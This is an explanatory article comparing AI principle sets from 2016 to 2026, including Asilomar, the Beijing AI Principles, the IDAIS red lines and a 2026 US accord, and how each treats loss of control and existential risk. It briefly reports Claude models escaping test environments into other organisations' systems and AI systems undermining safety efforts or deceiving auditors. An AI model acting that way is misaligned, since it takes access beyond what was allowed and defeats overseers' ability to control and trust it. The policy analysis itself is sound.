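# AI principles of countries and institutions compared, including what they say on long-term risk

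## What AI principles are and how two sets can be compared

AI principles are public statements about how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. Governments, international organisations, research institutes, campaign groups and companies have issued hundreds of them since 2016, usually as a short numbered list on subjects such as fairness, privacy and safety. Most carry no legal penalty, though some have led to laws that do. A few address dangers from AI far more advanced than what existed when they were written, including human extinction.

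The fourth of the eight items in the Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is typical. It begins, "AI development should respect and protect personal privacy". The expert committee that wrote the list did not specify which data this covers, who checks compliance, or what happens to a firm that ignores it. In the rest of the item, the committee called for boundaries and standards but supplied none.

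A principle set is a list of general statements, like this one, that a named body publishes as its own. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, used a similar definition when they began collecting such lists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They included texts that set out the proposer's values item by item, and excluded technical standards and the older principles for robots.

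A set of principles differs from a law, a technical standard or an internal policy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is a privacy law. Individuals can enforce their rights under it in court, and national authorities can fine a company that breaks it. A technical standard sets out what an auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, lists requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a certifier can pass or fail a firm against them. An internal policy binds a company's employees, and managers can change it without telling anyone outside the company.

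That last border is blurry. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 84 ethics documents, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) counted 24 addressed to the issuer's own members, staff or immediate circle, and 13 with no stated audience. The border between principles and law also shifts, because legislators borrow from principles. Most sets of principles are what lawyers call soft law, meaning texts that state expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own.

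### Who issues them, and what each issuer can enforce

A state has the most tools to enforce principles, since it can fine, license, prosecute, or refuse to buy. But a document issued by a government is not necessarily backed by any of these tools. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the US government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc explained in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026), and the courts limit how far a president can press companies or newspapers to follow. Even the agencies have followed it inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy Departments more than two months later.

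International bodies have fewer powers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, cannot fine anybody. They can persuade governments to adopt a text, ask them to report on it, and publish the results. The European Union is the exception among organisations of states because it makes law.

A research institute or campaign group cannot force anyone outside the organization to follow its principles. It has to rely on signatories' concern for their reputations and any embarrassment they would feel at breaking their word.

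Companies can enforce their principles on their own staff and products and, through terms of service, on customers. Outsiders usually have no way to make a company follow its principles, and the company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Jobin and colleagues reported early on that critics suspected firms of using high-level principles to turn social problems into technical ones, or to escape regulation altogether.

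### The vocabulary of long-term risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. Neither term has an agreed test, and some texts that use these terms don't define them.

The American order has made the second term harder to use. Giella reported that the order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever an existing US statute already covered as artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. That definition includes spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A federal document from after September 2026 may therefore have the phrase in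 its title but be only about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, but definitions differ on which events count. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI law, requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed many definitions and found no common one. Some include catastrophe, while others require only that oversight has failed.

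*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, sets the lowest threshold for it. The study treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and technically includes a chatbot that gets around one of its built-in restrictions.

Because of these differences, two governments could both promise to prevent loss of control and mean quite different things by it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. All four were losses of control on the loosest definition, but none was on Bengio and colleagues' definition, since as far as anyone has reported Anthropic could still stop the models.

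Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. A principle that a human must make the final decision directly addresses the passive kind, but it does much less to protect against a system that can deceive that human.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, from which humanity could still recover. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of damage that humanity could never undo. Loss of control can lead to either, and it can be permanent without killing everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes possible outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. A catastrophe can also happen without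 loss of control, for instance if a person uses an obedient AI system to make a biological weapon.

These terms are now used outside philosophy. In 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Experts disagree about how likely such harm is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

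That division is one reason drafters may deal with such risks without naming them. In the last of China's 2019 principles, the committee wrote, "Continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". People can sign that sentence whether they think AGI is ten years away or a fantasy. Leaving a risk unnamed also lets drafters avoid an argument over its definition that they might not settle. And some duties apply at every level of capability anyway. For example, a rule that people must be able to switch a system off covers both a factory robot and a superintelligence. But when a risk is unnamed, readers can't tell how seriously the drafters took the extreme case, or whether they thought about it at all.

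Searching for words is a poor way to find out whether a set of principles covers long-term risk. Zeng and colleagues began their search with "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence", and concluded that most of the 27 lists they had collected did not cover the topic. The Chinese principles of 2019 contain none of these terms, although the committee plainly had future, more capable systems in mind. False matches are now just as easy to get, because a search would flag any American federal text that uses "Super Intelligence" as its ordinary word for software. A comparison therefore needs to record both whether such a term appears in each text and whether any duty in the text would apply to an AI system far more capable than today's.

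### Scope, wording and enforcement

Three measures make it possible to compare texts that differ in length, language and purpose.

The scope of a text is who and what it covers. It may apply to everyone who develops or uses AI or only to a government's own agencies, and to all software or only to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time). It may include or exclude research. Texts also differ in the harms they address. For example, one may discuss discrimination at length but not mention weapons.

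A comparison of wording starts with the verbs, because "may" permits, "should" urges and "must" requires. It also looks at whether the drafters named the risks they had in mind. A company's promise to test whether its AI can help with chemical weapons is much easier for an outsider to check than a promise to avoid misuse.

Shared vocabulary can hide disagreement. Zeng and colleagues noticed that "transparency" is sometimes meant to serve fairness, by letting people contest decisions, and sometimes safety, by letting engineers trace failures. They also found "self-improvement" treated as a danger in advanced AI systems but a virtue in researchers. Translation makes comparison harder still. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against attack, so the translators of the 2019 principles wrote "safe/secure". Chinese drafters also use the same verb, *ying* or *yingdang*,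 in both principles and statutes, but translators tend to write "should" in principles and "shall" in statutes. So the word "should" in a translation from Chinese is weak evidence that the original imposes a lesser duty.

Enforcement is any means of getting people to follow a principle. Some principles have none, or only publicity. Stronger measures, in rough order, are reporting duties, outside audits, conditions in government contracts, compulsory ethics review (a committee examines a project before it starts), licences, fines and prosecution. The order is only rough because losing a large government contract, for example, may hurt a firm more than a fine. The wording of a principle can also matter less than its enforcement, since a "must" that no authority polices can have less effect than a "should" that a buyer has written into a contract.

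A set of principles that ranks higher on one measure often ranks lower on another. For example, the Chinese principles of 2019 are far wider in scope than the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Chinese principles apply to developers, users and other parties, and cover subjects from bias to the environment. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. The main verb in both is "should". The accord is more specific about danger, and includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks that companies should monitor.

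Neither set of principles carries a legal penalty. The accord does provide for an internal team to check a company's controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and a board committee to see that problems get fixed. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The Chinese committee asked for an accountability mechanism but did not set one up itself.

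### The cases, 2016 to 2026

The first lists came mainly from companies and researchers. In 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published ten rules for AI, and the Partnership on AI, an industry and research alliance, published its tenets. The Asilomar AI Principles followed in 2017, and Google and OpenAI issued theirs in 2018. Governments followed in 2019, when an EU expert group, the OECD and China's expert committee all published principles within three months of one another, as did a group of Beijing research institutes. Trump signed an order on the US government's own use of AI in December 2020. In 2021 China's committee added ethical norms and UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation. Binding rules came next: China regulated generative AI services in 2023 and the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Governments also began to issue joint declarations on the most capable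 models, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the United States, by contrast, Trump signed three orders in July 2025 to promote AI exports, speed up construction and keep ideological bias out of government AI, which HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* summarises. In June 2026, three months before the accord, he set up federal vetting of advanced models before release, but Newsday reported that developers could choose whether to take part.

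| Text | Issuer | Year | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit | 2017 | None; individuals may sign |
| OpenAI Charter; Google's AI principles | The companies | 2018 | Company promises, which the issuer can rewrite |
| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | EU expert group | 2019 | Advice |
| Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and partners | 2019 | None |
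| OECD AI Principles | OECD | 2019, revised 2024 | Non-binding recommendation to governments |
| Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI | Chinese national expert committee | 2019 | Soft law |
| Order on trustworthy AI in government | US president | 2020 | Binding on federal agencies |
| Ethical Norms for a New Generation of AI | Chinese national expert committee | 2021 | Soft law |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | 2021 | Non-binding recommendation to governments |
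| Interim Measures on generative AI | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies | 2023 | Binding regulation |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 2023 | Political declaration |
| AI Act | European Union | 2024 | Law, with fines |
| Three orders on AI | US president | 2025 | Binding on federal agencies |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US president and six companies | 2026 | Voluntary pledge |

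"Western" is a loose label for some of these. It covers the governments and institutions of North America, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which disagree with one another. The EU fines companies for conduct that the US federal government leaves to their discretion. There is disagreement within the United States too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to Trump's renaming order with an order under which state agencies keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Several of the best-known texts can't usefully be called Western. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and joined in adopting UNESCO's recommendation. Japan, which has four documents in Jobin and colleagues' review, fits neither camp.

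The label "Chinese" needs the same care because it can cover documents from a research institute in Beijing, an expert committee and an internet regulator. These bodies have different powers and different readers, and only the regulator can order a company to do anything. Comparing the regulator's rules with Google's principles would show a large gap in enforcement, mostly because one is a regulation and the other is a company's promise.

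## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and later statements by scientists

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at the 2017 conference agreed on 23 principles for AI, the last of which is about superintelligence. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose three founders all spoke at the conference, called it a sequel to the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico (CSER, 2017).

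### Drafting and voting

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the list came about. The organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and merged those that overlapped. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, improved some principles, added several new ones, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone present about every version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

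If a principle needed 90% support to be included, just over 10% of attendees could block it, which favours principles that commit nobody to much.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups 23 principles under three headings. Principles 1 to 5 are about research: it should aim for beneficial intelligence, investors should also fund work on safety and law, and researchers should cooperate with one another and talk to policymakers. Principles 6 to 18, on ethics and values, cover many of the same topics as other lists of the period, including safety, privacy, dignity, shared prosperity and explanations when AI causes harm or influences a court. Principles 19 to 23 cover "longer-term issues".

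Some of the earlier principles also matter for long-term risk. Under Principle 5, teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Under Principle 10, designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure the systems' goals stay aligned with human values. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who signed the principles, thought Principle 10 was too narrow, because an AI system that only advises a human decision-maker also needs the right values. Under Principle 16, people should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI.

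The Asilomar principles use "should" almost everywhere. They use "must" only in principle 13, on personal liberty, and principles 21 and 22, on catastrophic risks and self-improving AI.

### The five longer-term principles

Principle 19 states that there is no consensus on how capable AI could become, and that "we" should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits. "We" presumably means the signatories, or anyone who plans for AI. A government would break this principle if it left human-level AI out of its plans because its advisers thought it impossible, but a company that confidently predicted superintelligence within two years would not, because the principle warns only against overconfidence about what AI will never be able to do.

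Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list but disliked this item. He agreed with it as a matter of scientific method, but thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville disagreed. He argued that cryptographers assume the worst case, and that if AI researchers do the same and turn out to be wrong, they will still be in a good position. Weld's complaint was that superintelligence distracts people from nearer problems, so this argument answers him only if preparing for the worst case takes little effort away from those problems. Researchers still disagree about whether principles should address superintelligence at all.

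Principle 20, the vaguest of the five, says that advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and should be managed with "commensurate care and resources". It does not specify who should do this, or how much money or staff would be enough, so only near-total neglect would clearly breach it. Kay Firth-Butterfield, another signatory, expected profound change well before AI was "advanced", and doubted that existing institutions encourage long-term planning.

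Under Principle 21, risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". If "expected impact" is read in the statistical sense, as the size of an event multiplied by its probability, an unlikely catastrophe can deserve more effort than a likely accident.

Suppose a hospital's AI system has a 50% chance of developing a fault that would kill 200 people. The expected loss is 0.5 × 200 = 100 deaths. Suppose also that a more advanced system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill 80 million people, about 1% of humanity. The expected loss is 80,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 8,000 deaths. If effort is proportional to expected loss, the catastrophe should get 80 times as much effort as the hospital fault, even though it will almost certainly never happen. For human extinction at the same odds, the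 expected loss is about 800,000 deaths, before counting any future generations.

The weak point is that nobody can measure the 1 in 10,000 chance. An analyst who put it at 1 in 10 million would get an expected loss of 8 deaths, and could give the catastrophe less than a tenth of the effort that the hospital fault gets. Two companies could therefore spend very different sums on preventing the same catastrophe and both claim to follow principle 21. A company would most clearly breach the principle if it published its own estimate of a risk and then did far less than the estimate implied. The principle also leaves out how much a given amount of effort would reduce each risk, which a planner would want to know. A reader who doesn't know the statistical term might take "expected impact" to mean the impact that people expect, in which case the principle would not cover the unlikely catastrophe.

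Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It does not prohibit building such systems. The duty would fall mainly on developers, and running such a system with no special precautions would be a breach, but the principle does not specify which measures count as strict. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, because a system might become able to copy itself without anyone intending it.

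Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all of humanity "rather than one state or organization". A government that built it to dominate rival countries, or a company that built it purely for its shareholders, would violate the principle. A violation would be difficult to prove because it depends on motive, and any developer can claim to be working for humanity, as OpenAI did in its Charter a year later. The principle also presupposes that building superintelligence is acceptable if the purpose is good, and it does not require the builders to know how to control it.

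### Endorsements and the California resolutions

The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). By 2023 the principles had 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. A resolution by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The resolution expressed the legislature's opinion and created no duties. The Future of Life Institute called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

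Five years later another member of the Assembly introduced a nearly identical resolution. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), it passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0, went to the Senate's judiciary committee and got no further. An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) hearing listed no organisations supporting or opposing it. The analyst also wrote that the measure did not specifically address the threat of extinction, although the analysis reprints principle 21, which refers to "existential risks". The unanimous votes are therefore weak evidence that California's legislators had thought much about the longer-term principles.

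The list itself has no reporting duty, auditor or complaints procedure, so a signatory who breaks a principle risks only some embarrassment.

### The two open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter quoted Asilomar principle 20 and complained that nobody was doing the planning that principle called for. The institute counts 31,810 signatories, but no leading lab paused. The demand was much more specific than the Asilomar principles, and an outsider could have checked compliance more easily, because the letter set a starting date, a minimum length and a named model as its threshold.

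Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. The statement doesn't commit signatories to any particular action. They also included two prominent Chinese scientists: Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng, who had led the early survey of AI principles at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

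### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 Zhang, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao brought Chinese and Western scientists together at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum supports. Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The participants warned that "uncontrolled frontier AI development" could pose unacceptable risks to humanity, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

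The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, led to a more specific text. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five things that AI systems should never do or be able to do:

- copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability;
- take actions that unduly increase their own power and influence;
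- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are likely, or able, to cross any of the other lines.

The first of these goes further than Asilomar's principle 22, which allowed developers to build a system that improves itself, subject to strict controls. The Beijing wording rules out any system that can improve itself without a person's approval and help, whether or not anyone designed it to. A limit on what a system is able to do also has a practical advantage, because evaluators can test for an ability before release instead of waiting for misbehaviour that might be irreversible.

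The Beijing signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. They wanted governments to immediately require developers to register AI models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. Countries would have access to global markets only if their AI rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems wouldn't cross a line, whether by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The signatories also said that AI developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Asilomar AI Principles had called only for "commensurate" effort, which nobody can audit, whereas a one-third share could be audited, at least once people agreed on what counts as safety research.

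The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials in a private meeting. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but the meeting did not commit them to anything.

Participants in the third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, described AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country and that countries need to supply together. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes international agreements for emergencies, a framework under which developers demonstrate that their systems are safe, and research into independent ways of verifying such claims. In the version printed in Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the framework would require developers to convince their own country's authorities that a system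 will not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing dialogue.

In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai to discuss deception by AI systems. The word "deception" doesn't appear in the Asilomar principles. In Beijing the scientists had treated deception as something to prevent, but in Shanghai they stated that some systems already had "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave examples. They asked governments to require safety testing and monitoring before and after release, and called for red lines that an international body could help verify. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reported in its *Special Edition* that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who took part, also discussed safety privately with Chinese officials.

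The fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, was mostly about people misusing AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected non-state groups with little technical skill to obtain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and misuse of biology to follow soon after. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks covered only AI acting alone, so it would not apply to a criminal who directs each step of an attack. The London signatories also mentioned loss of control, but as one of the broader challenges ahead.

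Yao and Zhang signed all five statements, as did Bengio and Russell. Several other Chinese participants signed repeatedly, according to the organisers' page and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Dialogue | Other Chinese signatories included |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Yi Zeng; Zhang Hongjiang (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) |
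| Beijing, 2024 | Fu Ying; Xue Lan (Tsinghua); Yi Zeng; Huang Tiejun (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence); Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI); Li Hang (ByteDance) |
| Venice, 2024 | Fu Ying; Xue Lan; Yi Zeng; Zhang Hongjiang; Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Fu Ying; Xue Lan; Wei Kai (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology); Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |

Some of these people are close to Chinese policymaking. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, Xue Lan chaired the expert committee that wrote China's 2019 principles, and Wei Kai works at a research academy under the industry ministry. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had led work on the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. The signatures show that worry about loss of control extends beyond the West, but the signatories acted as individuals and did not commit the Chinese government or their employers.

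### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is much shorter than the Asilomar list. In its one operative sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

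The institute's 2017 conference approved of superintelligence if its builders had the right purpose. The 2025 statement also requires scientists to agree that it is safe and the public to want it.

Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang also signed this statement. Other signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, the political strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures by June 2026.

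Russell argued that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition on safety better than the one on public support. A developer that convinced every scientist its system was safe would still have to wait for public support. The signatories do call for a "prohibition" until both conditions are met.

The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The definition of superintelligence is also loose. The statement's introduction refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold that a developer would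 reach sooner.

The institute released a US opinion poll alongside the statement. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing, largely unregulated approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting the 5% from 100%. The 64% figure better measures support for the statement's first condition, though only among Americans.

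In March 2026 a coalition that included the institute, trade unions and religious groups put the same two conditions into a longer list, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The text on *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats almost exactly the wording of Asilomar's principle 16 on delegating decisions. But the coalition dropped the 2017 approach to self-improvement and said that developers must not design AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

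By September 2026 some heads of government were using similar language at the United Nations. Writing for the institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but also wanted practical solutions.

### Vague wording, invited authors and no means of checking

Some readers have found these statements too vague to be useful. Futurism wrote that the Venice text was full of remedies but "relatively vague on what these exact risks are". The Beijing red lines do name particular dangers, and the Shanghai text added examples of AI systems behaving deceptively. But much of the Beijing text depends on the words "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently", which regulators acting in good faith could apply differently. The signatories knew this and asked for methods of turning the lines into tests before there was any serious risk of a system crossing them.

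The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as "invite-only", so the 90% at Asilomar was 90% of people the institute had chosen. That is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2017. Signature counts are weak evidence too, because people who disagree with a statement don't sign it. In the institute's defence, it surveyed participants repeatedly and published Weld's criticism beside the praise. The organisers of the later statements also sought a wider range of people, including Chinese scientists for the dialogues and a politically mixed group for the 2025 statement. The poll is better evidence of public opinion than any number of signatures, since it included people who disagreed, though a campaign group with a position on the question released it.

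The lack of verification is harder to answer. Outsiders could not tell whether a signatory was following most of the Asilomar principles, and a country that agreed to stop developing superintelligence would want to know that its rivals had stopped too. The scientists at the dialogues proposed registration, international audits and research on verification to address this, but governments would have to do most of that work.

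Their findings on deception make the task more difficult. If an AI system can mislead its testers, an auditor might pass a system that has already crossed a red line. Registration by computing power avoids this problem because inspectors can count chips without relying on the model's output, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

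## The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, usually called the Beijing AI Principles, on 25 May 2019, about three weeks before China's central government published its own principles. Yi Zeng led the drafting and included superintelligence in the principles. He was later one of the Chinese scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

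BAAI is a research institute backed by China's science ministry and Beijing's city government, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the principles on the day they were released. *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), by the law firm CMS, lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the alliance's members.

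### The 15 principles

Seven of the principles are about research and development. They say AI should benefit people and the environment, serve humanity, and include people whom developers easily overlook. Researchers should take concrete steps to reduce the ethical, legal and social risks of their products. They should keep making AI systems more reliable and controllable, design them to be fair and auditable, and share platforms so that nobody monopolises data. A few weeks after the release, Zeng told China Daily that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in evaluating the long-term social and economic effects of what they build.

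Three of the 15 principles are about use. Users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended, and people whom AI affects should receive education and training to help them adapt. The third principle, on informed consent, is the most specific of the 15 and calls for ways to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens. For example, if a photo app's owner started using customers' pictures to train a facial recognition system, the customers should be able to withdraw them.

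The last five principles are about governance. Under them, policymakers should be cautious about promoting applications that could have huge effects on employment. Countries and institutions should cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race". Governments should revise their rules as the technology develops, experts should write more detailed guidelines for particular fields, and everyone should plan for the long term.

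The principles use "should" throughout and never "must". In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp worked from the Chinese original and found no significant difference from the official English version, apart from some mistranslations.

### The "Long-term Planning" principle

The final principle, which is two sentences long, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. Augmented intelligence here means people whose abilities have been extended by technology, such as a brain-computer interface. The principle also recommends considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature".

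The idea came from earlier research in which Zeng and colleagues found that most existing lists of principles ignored AGI and superintelligence. They recommended "long-term strategic design" for both, so that people could prepare for the risks in advance. Five months later, Zeng had a set of principles that followed this recommendation and, unlike the Asilomar list, named AGI.

The principle is weakly worded, however. It recommends encouraging research and considering designs, but does not specify who should do so. A science ministry would breach it by discouraging all research on the risks of AGI, but a company could build a superintelligence next year without breaching it, because the principle sets no limit on development and no condition that a developer must meet first.

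Such a company's duties would come from the earlier principles, which say that AI should not harm human beings and that developers should make "continuous efforts" to improve controllability. Both apply to AI systems of any capability. But a developer could release a system it could not fully control and still claim to be making continuous efforts.

Another governance principle, "Adaptation and Moderation", works against long-term planning. It says that governance measures should match AI's "development status", partly so that they don't hinder its proper use. This is sensible for a technology whose faults appear gradually and can be repaired, but for superintelligence, rules that matched the current state of development might come too late. Presumably research and planning were meant to come early and restrictions later, but the Beijing AI Principles don't explain how anyone would know when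 to switch.

The table compares the Beijing text with the five longer-term principles from Asilomar.

| Subject | Asilomar principles 19 to 23 | Beijing AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of future AI | Avoid strong assumptions about them | Not covered |
| AGI | Not named | Research its potential risks |
| Superintelligence | Develop only for widely shared ideals and all humanity | Research its potential risks |
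| Catastrophic or existential risk | Plan and mitigate in proportion to expected impact | Not named |
| Recursive self-improvement and self-replication | Strict safety and control measures | Not covered |
| Augmented intelligence | Not covered | Research its potential risks |
| Nature | Not covered | AI should always benefit it |
| "Optimizing Symbiosis" | Not covered | A philosophy for coping with AI's impact |
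| Main verb | "Should" in three, "must" in two | "Should" |

The Asilomar principles are more useful to anyone worried about loss of control, because they require safeguards for a specific dangerous kind of system. The Beijing principles cover harm to a wider range of beings. If a superintelligence made everyone rich by destroying most of the world's wild species, its developers might satisfy Asilomar's principle 23, which is only about humanity, but they would violate the Beijing principle.

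"Optimizing Symbiosis" is harder to interpret. The phrase appears in the principle on harmony and cooperation, which is mainly about cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions, and the drafters did not define it. In the 2020 slides *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng traced it to Confucian ideas of harmony within families and between countries, and extended it to harmony between humans and AI. The 2019 text alone gives readers little reason to think the phrase means living alongside machines.

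### Whether the text puts the collective first

Chinese AI ethics is often read as putting the collective before the individual. MERICS argues this about Chinese policy in general. It says Chinese debates about algorithms are framed around the interests of the collective, which the party-state claims that it alone represents.

The Beijing AI Principles do not rank the collective above the individual, though some of their wording fits that reading. The stated aim is to support "a community of common destiny", a favourite phrase of Chinese diplomacy, and research should conform to "the overall interests of mankind". But the next sentence is "Human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights should be sufficiently respected." The principle on informed consent also protects users' "own rights and interests".

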